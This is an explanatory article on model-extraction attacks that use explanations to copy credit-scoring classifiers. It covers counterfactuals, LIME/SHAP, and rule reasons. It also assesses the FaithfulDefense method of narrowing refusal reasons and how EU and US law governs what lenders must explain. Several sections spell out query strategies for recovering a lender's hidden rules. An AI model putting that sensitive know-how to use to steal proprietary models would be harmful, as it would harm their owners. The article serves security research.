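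The worst case is much worse for larger models. With ten thresholds on each of five features, the bound is 322,101 queries, while the best possible attack on some of these models would need only 101. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that splits the space this way can have a better worst-case ratio.

Their measured counts are far lower. They attacked random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, trained on the COMPAS data:

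| Trees in the forest | Nodes (average) | Queries for an exact copy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

The number of queries grew much more slowly than the number of nodes, because the trees in a large forest repeat one another and a single smaller tree can often make the same decisions. The COMPAS data also had only five features, three of them yes-or-no, so there were few possible ways to split it.

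Khouna and colleagues gave each of the two older counterfactual attacks 3,000 queries, and both reached 98 to 100 per cent agreement on the test data. The researchers fixed the number of queries in advance, so the older attacks may have needed fewer. On single decision trees, the new attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than the method of Tramèr and colleagues, which requires the service to reveal which leaf of the tree each case reached. The advantage was smaller for large trees on the datasets with the most features.

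In most of the experiments in the Tree Reconstruction Attack paper, older attacks did worse with exact nearest counterfactuals than with the more varied ones from a common explanation tool. The Tree Reconstruction Attack uses the fact that no input closer to the original than the nearest counterfactual changes the decision, while ordinary surrogate training ignores it. So how much an explanation reveals beyond the predictions depends on whether the attacker knows how to use it.

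The attack assumes that the attacker can choose any region and the service will find the nearest counterfactual within it or guarantee that there is none. Magara and colleagues object that real explanation services rarely offer this. A lender that gives each refused applicant one counterfactual doesn't. An interactive tool that lets applicants hold constant what they can't change and search over the rest would come much closer, especially if it also explained approvals.

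### Feature attributions

Attributions seem to help an attacker less, although the first results suggested otherwise. AUTOLYCUS, the attack built on LIME and SHAP, starts from a few cases of each class, changes the features with the highest attribution scores, and queries the model on the changed cases. It produced a close copy of a model for breast-cancer data in 100 queries. But the experiments tested the attack as a whole, so the results did not show how much the scores contributed.

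Magara and colleagues examined it in detail in *CUTPURSE*. They used six datasets, including census records, handwritten digits, breast tumours and mushrooms, and five types of model, from logistic regression to random forests. For each of the 30 combinations, they trained the target ten times on different splits of the data and gave the attacker 1,000 queries, or 100 for the tumour dataset. The original study had reported the best of several surrogates, chosen using the same test cases it was scored on. *CUTPURSE* reported the average, which removes this selection bias.

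The researchers first replaced the top-scoring features with randomly picked ones, which should have lowered agreement if the scores had helped. Following the SHAP scores rather than using random features changed agreement by −0.16 percentage points on average, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.77 to +1.35. With LIME the change was −0.64 points. The effect varied widely between models. On the mushroom data, SHAP scores raised agreement by 9.8 points for a decision tree and lowered it by 11.2 for logistic regression. The researchers found no rule for predicting which models benefit.

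LIME also reports bin edges, the values at which it divides each feature into ranges. AUTOLYCUS uses these to choose its next queries, setting a feature just outside its current range. This added 6.66 points on average, and up to 41, compared with moving the feature by one unit, probably because the steps are larger. Raising an income of 4,000 by 1 wastes a query, while raising it past the next bin edge at 18,000 tests a very different applicant.

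But LIME's default bin edges are quartiles, which attackers can compute from their own data. Magara and colleagues compared the service's edges with the attacker's in the 12 combinations where edges had reliably helped. The service's edges did 0.71 points worse on average, a difference that could be due to chance. For some models, an attacker needed only one example of each class to compute useful edges.

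The service's edges were clearly better than the attacker's own only when the attacker's data left out most of the classes. When the data included only 6 of 17 crops or 4 of 10 digits, the service's edges were 5.41 points better. Even then, using the attacker's own edges was about 20 points better than using none.

Magara and colleagues then built an attack, also called CUTPURSE, that uses no explanations. It computes its own edges, spreads its first queries more widely, and searches for the boundary between cases with different predictions. Average agreement over all 30 combinations was as follows:

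| Attack | What it uses from the service | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random features, no bin edges | Predictions | 68.8 |
| AUTOLYCUS without bin edges | Predictions and scores | 69.6 |
| AUTOLYCUS | Predictions, scores and bin edges | 76.3 |
| Random features, attacker's own edges | Predictions | 76.8 |
| CUTPURSE | Predictions | 80.1 |

LIME explanations appear to add 7.5 points to the weakest attack, but they add nothing for an attacker who computes quartiles. An owner deciding whether explanations are dangerous should therefore compare the best attack that uses them with the best that doesn't. The formula for marginal leakage instead compares the same attack with and without explanations, which can overstate the danger if nobody would use that attack without them.

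The result applies to attackers who have relevant data, know what type of model they are copying, and receive probabilities along with decisions. It also covers only one use of the scores, which is choosing which features to vary. CUTPURSE doesn't test attacks that calculate a model's weights from the scores. For a linear model, if the explainer treats the features as independent, the exact SHAP value of a feature is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An attacker could then make two queries that differ in every feature and find each weight by dividing the change in the SHAP value by the change in the feature.

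Results for image classifiers are more mixed. Oksuz and colleagues single out the DTMEA attack because it compares predictions alone with predictions plus attributions in an otherwise similar design. Training the surrogate to imitate both raised its accuracy by at most 1.25 and 1.53 points on two simple datasets, and by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones.

### Learning rules from stated reasons

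None of the 13 copying attacks in the review by Oksuz and colleagues uses rule explanations, the kind that FaithfulDefense is meant to make safe. The closest evidence comes from learning theory, where researchers have asked how much faster a learner improves if a teacher gives reasons.

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studies a learner who classifies cases one at a time and justifies each answer by naming a similar earlier case. If the learner is wrong, the teacher gives the right answer and one feature that separates the two cases. In the paper's example, the learner calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water.

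The theory assumes that the cases fall into m groups, each with a single label, and that some feature separates any two groups with different labels. The learner keeps a list of at most one case per group, with a set of conditions attached to each. Every mistake adds one condition to the list. No group needs more than m conditions, so the learner makes at most m² mistakes. In an experiment with 101 animals, 21 features and seven classes, the learner made 14 mistakes in one run before it got every animal right.

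For a rule set with m rules of k conditions each, a variant of the method makes at most m(k + 1) mistakes. With k = 2, the limit is six for the two-rule lender. Neither limit depends on the number of features, so a longer application form wouldn't raise either one. Dasgupta and colleagues contrast this with learning rule sets from labels alone, which is computationally intractable in the standard setting. The contrast is less sharp for a copier, who, unlike a learner in the standard setting, can choose which cases to submit.

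A lender that states the whole rule is more helpful than this teacher. Suppose the copier predicts approval unless the case fits a rule the lender has already stated. Its predicted refusals are always correct, because the rules have no exceptions. When it wrongly predicts approval, the lender states a new rule. The copier therefore makes at most one mistake per rule, or two for this lender.

These limits are on the number of mistakes, but an attacker has to plan for the number of queries. An attacker who submits only applicants with clean payment records will never discover the second rule, even if the lender explains the first one honestly. Being told a rule saves the attacker from having to map it, but the attacker still has to find the next one.

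Suppose an application has 50 yes-or-no details and the lender refuses anyone who meets two particular conditions. An attacker who has one refusal and no reason for it can change 25 details at once. If the lender approves the altered application, at least one of those details matters, and if it still refuses, none of them does. Halving the candidates each time finds one condition in six queries. Another query, changing everything except that condition, shows that there is a second. Six more find it, and a last one confirms that there isn't a third. Being told the rule would have saved the attacker these 14 queries. The estimate assumes that the altered applications don't trigger another rule and that the lender doesn't notice how odd they look, so the real saving is probably larger.

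*Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) extends the theory to teachers who make errors and proves limits that still don't depend on the number of features.

*Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) gives an upper bound proportional to m²k + mk² on the number of mistakes in the hardest setting, where k is now the number of times the teacher departs from the protocol. A few wrong reasons would therefore slow a learner but not stop it.

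It is hard to predict how much altered reasons would slow copying. In *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025) found that a single quantity determines the best possible number of mistakes when the teacher is perfect. When the teacher is imperfect, that quantity no longer determines the number, although its counterpart still does in ordinary online learning, where the learner gets only labels. So an owner can't work out how much altered reasons would leak just by knowing how much true ones leak.

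The number of groups, m, is smaller when the teacher's reasons are more general. If the teacher describes nearly every case separately, there are almost as many groups as cases, and the limit on mistakes becomes useless to the learner. FaithfulDefense relies on the same effect when it replaces one broad reason with many narrow ones.

### When a lender's reasons leak most

Gradients and region-by-region counterfactuals leak the most, but a lender has little reason to offer either. Rankings of features leak little if the attacker has some relevant data. Single counterfactuals and true rules fall in between, and are the explanations a refused applicant is most likely to find useful.

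How much explanations leak depends on what else the lender reveals and what the attacker already knows. An attacker who sees exact scores can reconstruct a good deal of the model without explanations, so each explanation adds less than it would if the lender said only yes or no. Explanations that show where the boundary lies also help an attacker who guesses at random more than one who can choose sensible queries using records from the same population.

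How much explanations add probably depends most on how many queries an attacker can make. If mapping one rule takes about 14 queries, stated reasons would save an attacker roughly 140 on a model with ten such rules. That could decide whether someone who can submit only 100 applications succeeds. It would matter much less to Zhong and colleagues' simulated attackers, who had 2,000 queries each. Giving them a narrow reason instead of a broad one would add at most the number of queries the broad one would have saved them.

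## Whether narrow reasons slow an attacker

Zhong and colleagues' ideal for FaithfulDefense is that an attacker who gets a narrow reason with each refusal should learn little more than one who gets only the refusal. The method sometimes came close to this in their experiments, but the simulated attackers took every reason at face value.

### How the researchers tested it

They used three public credit datasets:

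| Dataset | What the model predicts | People | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Whether a borrower will default | 10,459 | 23 |
| German credit | Whether a credit application succeeds | 1,000 | 20 |
| Kaggle loans | Whether a loan application succeeds | 480 | 11 |

For each dataset, they trained a rule set on 80 per cent of the people and kept the rest to measure how well an attacker could copy it. The attacker could submit 2,000 cases, and knew how common each value of each feature was but not which values tend to go together. For example, the attacker would know what share of the lender's applicants rent and what share are aged 20 or under, but not how many of the young applicants rent.

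The attackers chose their queries in one of three ways:

1. Submit a random case that fits none of the reasons received so far.
2. Use active learning, which looks for the cases whose answers should teach the surrogate most, again outside the earlier reasons.
3. Take a refused case and move one feature just past the boundary in its reason, starting with the features that earlier reasons mentioned most often.

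After every 50 queries, the attacker trained a new surrogate on everything collected so far. The researchers tried three types of surrogate: a single decision tree at most five tests deep, a random forest, and gradient-boosted trees. With each type, the attacker also used the true reasons received so far to predict refusals.

The researchers compared three versions of FaithfulDefense (greedy, exact, and exact with random conditions filling any unused places) with four alternatives: stating the plain rule, adding random conditions to it, giving a LIME explanation, and giving no explanation. They allowed three added conditions in the main experiments and five and seven in repeat runs. They tested LIME only with the third way of choosing queries, and excluded SHAP because it gives scores rather than conditions that an attacker could check against another applicant.

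### What the attackers learned

One measure was coverage, the share of refused people in the test data who fitted at least one reason the attacker had received. Narrow reasons covered fewer of them than plain rules or rules with random conditions did, on all three datasets and with all three ways of choosing queries. Raising the limit to five or seven lowered coverage for every method, and FaithfulDefense still had the lowest. Of the three ways of choosing queries, moving one feature past a stated boundary usually raised coverage fastest.

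The method favors reasons that fit few people, so low coverage is unsurprising. Still, the result shows that reasons chosen on the owner's data also fit few people outside that data, and that coverage stays low as reasons accumulate. But coverage includes only the refusals an attacker can read directly from a stated reason, not those they could infer.

Agreement measures the copy's quality more directly. On the FICO and German data, attackers who received narrow reasons usually made more errors than those who received plain rules or random additions, even after all 2,000 queries. Sometimes they did about as badly as attackers who received no explanation. The pattern was similar when the surrogate was a random forest, and it generally held on these two datasets with five and seven added conditions. The advantage of narrow reasons was "less obvious" on the Kaggle data.

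Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that the defence works better on larger datasets. Three datasets are too few to separate the effect of size from that of their other differences. The Kaggle model was trained on only 384 people, while the attacker collected 2,000 decisions, more than five times as many. With so many decisions, the attacker may have had little left to learn from any explanation. The Kaggle test set also had only 96 people, so a small advantage would be hard to see.

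Boosted trees made a stronger surrogate than the other two types. The researchers reply that such a copy is a black box, so a thief couldn't use it to give faithful reasons. That would matter to a rival who wanted to use the copy to run a lending business, but not to someone trying to get a bad application past the original lender. Anyone with a good black-box copy can also query it as often as they like, and could train a readable model on its answers.

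### How far to trust the results

The paper shows these comparisons only as curves. It doesn't state how many extra queries an attacker needed to reach a given level of agreement, which is the comparison Oksuz and colleagues recommend. A lender reading it would learn that narrow reasons usually slow an attacker down, but not whether by 20 queries or 500. The text also doesn't state how many times the researchers ran each attack, which matters when two curves lie close together.

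The attackers could have been stronger too. The third way of choosing queries was inspired by AUTOLYCUS, which Magara and colleagues note crosses the boundary only by accident, because it never searches between a refused case and an approved one. When they added that search and a wider spread of starting queries to an otherwise similar attack, agreement rose by an average of 5.9 points on datasets with continuous features but fell by 1.7 points on purely categorical ones. A better attacker would probably also do better without explanations, so it is hard to guess whether the advantage of narrow reasons would grow or shrink.

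No one appears to have tested FaithfulDefense independently, although the researchers released their code. The review by Oksuz and colleagues, which covers the literature up to August 2026, lists no such test, and the experiments Magara and colleagues published that November cover only LIME and SHAP.

### The comparison with LIME

LIME can also explain a refusal with a set of conditions, but it does not guarantee that everyone who meets them is refused. Zhong and colleagues measured the resulting errors by using the explanations alone to predict who would be refused. LIME's false positive rate, the share of approved people wrongly predicted to be refused, was 19.78 per cent on the FICO data, 15.71 per cent on the German data and 3.33 per cent on the Kaggle data. The rate was zero for plain rules, random additions and FaithfulDefense, as it must be for any faithful reason.

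In some of the tests, FaithfulDefense protected the model as well as LIME or better for about the first 1,000 queries. After that, LIME protected the model slightly better because LIME's explanations contain errors. The researchers explain that an attacker can use true reasons directly as part of the copy. By then the attacker has many of them, and each predicts refusals without error. An attacker who did the same with LIME explanations of the FICO model would wrongly refuse about a fifth of the people the model approves, so the simulated attackers used LIME only to choose their next queries.

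The narrow reasons protected the model about as well as LIME did for 1,000 queries. Magara and colleagues stress that LIME's default cutoffs don't depend on the model. Zhong and colleagues don't state which settings they used, but if they used the defaults, their narrow reasons did about as well as explanations that contained none of the model's thresholds, even though the narrow reasons were true.

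### An attacker who compares reasons

A cleverer attacker would try to extract the complete rule that every faithful reason contains, by working out which conditions belong to it. No published experiment tests this attack on FaithfulDefense, so the case for it rests on reasoning. The invented lender can illustrate that reasoning.

Suppose the attacker gets two refusal letters. The 19-year-old's letter gives the reason "income under 5K, aged 20 or under, and renting". The self-employed applicant's letter gives "income under 5K, self-employed, and no dependants", a reason the lender chose with the exact method. If both reasons come from the same rule, every condition in that rule must appear in both. The only condition they share is "income under 5K", so the attacker has found the rule without submitting a query.

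Narrowing the reasons may even make it easier for an attacker to work out the lender's rule by comparing letters. The lender adds unusual details about each applicant, which are less likely to appear in the next applicant's letter, whereas the rule's own conditions appear in every letter.

An attacker who has only the 19-year-old's letter can change one detail at a time:

1. Apply as a 40-year-old tenant on 4K. The lender refuses, so age probably doesn't matter.
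2. Apply as a 40-year-old homeowner on 4K. The lender refuses again, so renting probably doesn't matter either.
3. Apply as a 40-year-old homeowner on 5K. The lender approves, so income does matter.

After three queries, the attacker is left with "income under 5K". If the lender had stated the plain rule, they would have needed none.

The simulated attackers who moved one feature past a stated boundary were already submitting queries like these. Given the 19-year-old's reason, such an attacker might have applied as a 21-year-old with otherwise identical details and been refused again. The attacker would have added that refusal to the surrogate's training data but left the age condition in the list of reasons. The surrogate might have learned the pattern from the data, but the attacker never removed a condition from a reason.

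### Why one test is not proof

If the lender approves a test applicant who meets all but one of the conditions in a reason for refusal, that proves the missing condition was needed, because the others were not enough for a refusal.

A refusal only suggests that the changed condition doesn't matter, because a different rule may have caught the altered applicant. The applicant with an income of 4K, four missed payments and a one-year-old account meets both of the lender's rules for refusal. The lender might give the reason "three or more missed payments, an account less than two years old, and renting". If the attacker changes the account's age to three years, the lender still refuses because of the low income, and the attacker wrongly concludes that account age doesn't matter. The same test would lead the attacker to discard the other two conditions too, leaving none.

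Comparing letters can mislead the attacker in the same way. That applicant's reason and the 19-year-old's have only renting in common, and the lender doesn't refuse people for renting. The attacker would learn this by applying as a tenant with a good income and a clean record.

The attacker can avoid most of these mistakes by making every detail as favourable as possible except the ones being tested. To test "income under 5K", they would apply with an income of 4,999, no missed payments, an old account, high savings and a house. If the lender refuses even this applicant, it presumably refuses everyone with an income under 5K.

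For the two-rule lender, that refusal would be proof because its rules are monotone, meaning that a lower income, another missed payment or a newer account can only hurt an applicant. But another lender might have a rule that applies only to applicants under 25 or over 60. The attacker may then not know which applicant is the most favourable, or there may not be one.

Attackers can still check a suspected rule by submitting varied applicants who fit it. If the lender would approve a tenth of such applicants, it would refuse 30 in a row only about 4 per cent of the time. Checking slows the attack by adding about 30 queries per rule to the handful needed to shorten the reason.

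### What learning theory adds

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed that removing conditions one at a time is enough to learn any monotone rule set exactly. The learner may ask two kinds of question. A membership query submits a case and gets the decision. An equivalence query proposes a whole rule set and learns either that it is correct or that it is wrong about a particular case. In the lender's terms, the method works as follows:

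1. Propose an empty rule set, which approves everyone. The answer is a refused case that it gets wrong.
2. List every condition that is true of this case.
3. Remove a condition from the list and submit a case that meets only the rest. If the lender refuses, leave the condition out. If it approves, put the condition back.
4. When every condition has had its turn, what remains is a rule. Add it to the proposal and ask again.

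For m rules and n possible conditions, this method takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. It also works when a case meets several rules, because exactly one rule remains at the end, as Kanade explains in *Computational Learning Theory*. While the list still contains two whole rules, removing a condition that only one of them uses leaves the other intact, so the lender still refuses and the condition stays out.

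The list in step 2 is the narrowest reason possible, yet the learner can reduce it to a rule in at most n queries. Protection against this attacker depends on how many conditions a reason has, not on how few people fit it. In the experiments, carefully chosen conditions protected the model better than random ones, but an attacker who removes conditions would need one query per condition in either case.

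That gives a rough estimate of how much protection a narrow reason adds. In the earlier example with 50 yes-or-no details, an attacker with one refusal and no reason needed 14 queries to find a rule with two conditions. If the rules are monotone, the figures compare as follows:

| What the lender states | Queries needed to find the rule |
|---|---|
| The plain rule | 0 |
| The rule and three added conditions | 5 |
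| The rule and five added conditions | 7 |
| The rule and seven added conditions | 9 |
| Nothing | 14 |

For ten such rules, narrow reasons would make the attacker use 50 to 90 queries in total. That is a real obstacle for someone who can submit only 100 applications, but it is less than a twentieth of the queries allowed in the experiments.

If a model has rules that rarely apply, an attacker may spend longer finding an applicant each rule refuses than shortening the reasons. Real lenders don't answer equivalence queries, which check a learner's copy of the model and return a counterexample if it is wrong. Kanade calls these queries a "mathematical convenience". Angluin proves that without such counterexamples, some monotone rule sets are practically impossible to learn exactly. With 40 conditions and 21 rules, a learner could need more than a million queries, because one rule may add only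 a single combination of details to those the other rules already refuse.

An attacker who will accept an approximate copy can submit realistic applicants until the lender makes a decision the copy did not predict. The lender's income rule refuses 120 in 1,000 applicants, so the attacker should encounter it after about 8 applications. The second rule refuses 20 of the remaining 880, so finding it should take about 44 more. Finding both rules therefore takes roughly 52 applications. If the lender's reasons add two conditions to each rule, the attacker needs another 7 applications to shorten them.

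The published analysis closest to this attack is *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022), which considers an auditor who wants to know whether a secret model uses a particular feature, such as a home postcode. If the model is a decision tree whose owner reveals the path behind each decision, the auditor can reach new branches by changing the input to flip one test on the path at a time. In the worst case the auditor has to learn the whole tree, but the number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. In the paper's experiments, the average number of queries was considerably lower than the number of nodes. Those paths had no conditions added to hide them. FaithfulDefense would give the auditor more conditions to test at each step, but the auditor could proceed in much the same way.

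### What the owner could do in response

If an applicant meets several rules, the owner can vary which one it states. This would spoil some comparisons between letters, because reasons from different rules may share only an irrelevant condition. But an attacker who invents applicants can give each one a single obvious fault. The owner also has no such choice if the model was converted from a decision tree.

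FaithfulDefense already reuses earlier reasons, so an attacker who changes only unlisted details keeps getting the same letter. Changing a listed detail defeats this. Once the applicant is 40, the lender can't repeat a reason that includes "aged 20 or under". If it refuses again, it has to give a different reason, which the attacker can compare with the first. The attacker can also get around a lender that adds renting to every reason it builds on the income rule so that comparisons never remove it. Every condition in a reason has to be true of the applicant, so the attacker only needs to apply as a homeowner.

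The owner could also hide the threshold. Yadav and colleagues note that a true explanation can describe a region that lies entirely beyond the applicant, away from the boundary, which teaches an auditor nothing beyond the decision itself. For example, the lender could tell someone with an income of 4K that it refuses everyone with an income of 4K or less. This reason is true and has no exceptions. Zhong and colleagues' argument about splitting rules would seem to justify it, but their definition doesn't allow it because the reason has to contain the original condition, "income under 5K". If the threshold were hidden, the attacker would need several more queries, but applicants could also be misled about how much they need to earn, as they can be by a noisy threshold.

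Leaving some queries unanswered would protect a model less than its owner might hope. In *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, Angluin and Slonim (1994) studied a learner whose membership queries go unanswered at random and stay unanswered when repeated. Even with half the answers missing, the learner can identify a monotone rule set exactly, though the expected number of queries grows at most in proportion to mn² instead of mn. The learner still gets correct answers to equivalence queries, which someone attacking a lender's model would have to replace with realistic applications.

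Owners of models that aren't monotone can take some reassurance from Angluin and Slonim, who report that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, choosing which cases to submit doesn't make rule sets in general any easier to learn. But that result concerns the hardest rule sets and learners who receive no reasons, so it may not apply to a short credit model whose owner explains every refusal.

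A firm limit on the number of applications would help most. It would also make narrow reasons more worthwhile, because an attacker who used queries to remove conditions would have fewer left for finding new rules. A limit wouldn't stop people from comparing letters that real applicants have received. Reusing reasons would leave fewer differences between those letters, but only giving no reasons at all would prevent comparison completely, and the law may not allow that.

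## What the law requires a refused person to be told

Giving no reasons would leave people with nothing to compare, but it would often break EU data protection law or US credit law. Neither explicitly covers reasons that a company has deliberately narrowed, so whether such reasons are lawful depends on how the law is interpreted.

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The leading EU judgment, from the Court of Justice, concerns a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had.

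The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" to reach her score. In 2019 an Austrian court found that this didn't let her understand how the agency had predicted her behaviour. The explanation also seemed to be wrong, because it indicated that her credit standing was very good, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

CK still got no more information, so a court in Vienna had to work out what the agency had to tell her. The court's expert wanted the agency to disclose the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value. Those intervals are thresholds, like the lender's 5K, and knowing them would help someone copy the model. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the agency had produced with the same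 formula in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check what she was told. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much of this the agency had to disclose under EU law.

### What a company has to explain

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and clear about which of the person's data the system used. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse a company from this duty.

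The Court also held that handing over an algorithm isn't enough, because neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible. It cited official guidelines that don't necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm. All of this favors Zhong and colleagues' approach.

The Court didn't rule separately on the expert's intervals. But it suggested that the Vienna court could find it enough for the agency to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could do this by telling the 19-year-old that it would have approved them on 5K, and that it would still have refused them at the age of 40. The Court offered this as one acceptable way to explain a credit profile, not as a duty, so Zhong and colleagues may be right that the law doesn't require recourse.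 Even so, a narrow reason is designed to hide the information that the Court thought might be enough.

Some altered explanations look harder to defend than narrow ones. If noise leads a lender to tell an applicant that the age of their account mattered most, when their income did, the lender hasn't described the principles it actually applied. The Court similarly said in CK's case that if the real assessment differed from the one the agency had described to her, the agency has to explain how it reached the real result.

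### Whether added conditions hide which data the model used

The narrow reason given to the 19-year-old lists age and renting alongside income, but the two-rule model uses neither age nor renting. It does use missed payments and the age of the account, to check whether the second rule applies, and the lender mentioned neither. An applicant who read the reason as a list of the data used would therefore be wrong about all four. If the judgment means what it appears to mean, that explanation is inadequate.

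The lender could add that its system uses income, missed payments and account age. This would probably meet the requirement, but anyone could then compare the list with the reason and rule out age and renting. An attacker would otherwise need several queries to learn this.

The lender could instead run the version of its model that splits the income rule by age. The system would then read the applicant's age, so it would be literally true that the lender had used it. A court might accept this, or it might object that the right to an explanation exists mainly so that people can contest decisions, and that contesting an age check is pointless if the check can't change the result. The judgment doesn't settle the question.

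People in the EU can check their data even if the lender doesn't give them a narrow reason for the refusal. A separate part of Article 15 gives them access to the data itself, so an applicant can discover that the lender has recorded the wrong income even if the explanation doesn't mention income.

Article 15 is also of limited use to an attacker. It gives people rights over data about themselves, so someone who invents 50 applicants has no right to 50 explanations. The lender still has to work out which applicants are invented, though.

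### Who decides about trade secrets

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit model could qualify, and its owner might cite FaithfulDefense as one of those steps.

A trade secret doesn't entitle a company to refuse all information. Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this general exclusion, because somebody has to balance the interests in each case.

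If a company believes that the information it owes someone contains a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court, rather than the company, then weighs the person's rights against the company's and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. This carries limited risk for the company, because the staff of data protection authorities have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave.

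With FaithfulDefense, by contrast, the model's owner decides how much to reveal each time it picks a reason. Whether that is a problem depends on what the lender must tell the 19-year-old. If a narrow reason is an adequate explanation, the lender is withholding nothing and doesn't need anyone's permission. If the lender must disclose the plain income rule, it can't decide alone to obscure that rule to protect itself from competitors. It would have to show the rule to the authority, which might agree that a narrow reason is a fair compromise. The Court did not indicate how to decide such a case.

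A lender with thousands of refusals would presumably prefer to have its method approved once. The judgment doesn't provide for this, and because the Court insists on case-by-case balancing, a general approval probably wouldn't bind anyone.

### The explanation right in the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* also covers decisions that people make based on an AI system's output, if the Act lists that use of AI as high-risk. The list includes credit assessment and employment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

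A narrow reason would fit this wording poorly. Income was a main element of the decision about the 19-year-old, but age and renting were not, and the applicant can't tell which of the three was a main element.

It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems but didn't change Article 86. Formally, then, the right has applied since August 2026.

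Article 86 may not help many people yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies credit and employment systems as high-risk won't apply until 2 December 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The amended Act also seems to exempt systems already in service before that date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private lender that starts using a model now and doesn't significantly change its design may therefore stay outside Article 86 for years. Lenders often retrain their models, though, and it isn't clear whether retraining counts as a significant change.

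For now, the GDPR is the more dependable of the two laws. If a lender's staff make the real decision, an applicant may have no right to an explanation under either law, although other credit rules may still provide one.

### Specific reasons under US credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse a loan or take other adverse action. Under Regulation B, the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the ...". A lender can't just tell people that they failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score. The regulation covers only credit, so it doesn't apply when an algorithm rejects someone for a job.

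Under the official commentary of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender doesn't have to give a set number of reasons, but the bureau thinks that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Zhong and colleagues tested adding as many as seven conditions to a rule. If each condition counts as a reason, even a rule that started with one condition would then give the applicant eight reasons.

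A lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. In the bureau's example, it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". So the two-rule lender could probably give the 19-year-old "income" as the reason and leave out the 5K.

Giving only "income" as the reason might protect the model better than giving a narrow reason. In the earlier examples, an attacker needed three queries to get from the narrow reason to the exact rule, but seven after the first refusal to find the income threshold, which "income" alone doesn't reveal. "Income" also gives applicants no figure to aim for, though it doesn't encourage them to wait for a birthday. The commentary on notices contains no exception for trade secrets, but it requires so little detail that a lender hardly needs one.

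Lenders also have 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of the decision. Each step in the search for a threshold depends on the previous answer, so a lender that always took the full 30 days would stretch those seven queries over seven months. An attacker with several accounts could get around this by submitting several incomes at once. The delay would also probably drive honest customers to other lenders.

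### Whether a lender can give a reason its model never used

The commentary appears to rule out giving the narrow reason. If a lender uses a credit scoring system, the reasons it gives must relate only to factors that the system scored. If a single factor leads to automatic refusal, as an income under 5K does in the two-rule model, the lender must disclose that factor. The narrow reason discloses income, but it adds age and renting, which the lender did not consider or score.

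The bureau takes a similar approach to lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgement. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a member of staff then refuses them, the lender must take its reasons from the staff member's review. It can't use a reason from the scoring stage, so it can hardly use one from outside the process.

An appendix to Regulation B, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also has sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. Under the appendix, a lender that used none of the listed factors can't comply by ticking the closest one.

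The commentary describes two ways to select reasons from a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, and to name the factors on which the applicant did worst by comparison. Take the points system from earlier, in which the lender refuses anyone with 3 points or more. Suppose that 60 per cent of the people approved with 2 points had a middling income and a new account, and the other 40 per cent had missed payments. For the applicant with an income of 4K, four missed payments and a one-year-old account, the comparison looks like this:

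| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people just approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Missed payments | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Age of account | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Applicant's age | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Renting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The lender would name income first and missed payments second. It could never name the applicant's age or renting, because nobody gets points for them. The other method, which compares the applicant with everyone who applied, would also give age and renting a difference of zero. Lenders may use a different method if it produces substantially similar results. FaithfulDefense probably wouldn't produce such results, because it selects reasons for low support.

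The method could also leave out too much. Under the commentary, a lender can't omit any factor that was a principal reason for refusal. FaithfulDefense gives only one rule, so it might tell this applicant about income and a few added conditions but not about the missed payments. The notice that Zhong and colleagues propose doesn't identify the other reasons. The lender could reply that income alone was enough for a refusal, so it was the only principal reason. That reply might succeed because the commentary doesn't define "principal".

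The argument about splitting rules doesn't help much here, because it shows that an equivalent model could have considered age, while the commentary is about what the lender actually considered. A lender that ran the split model would consider age but would have trouble presenting it as a principal reason, because the decision would have been the same at any age.

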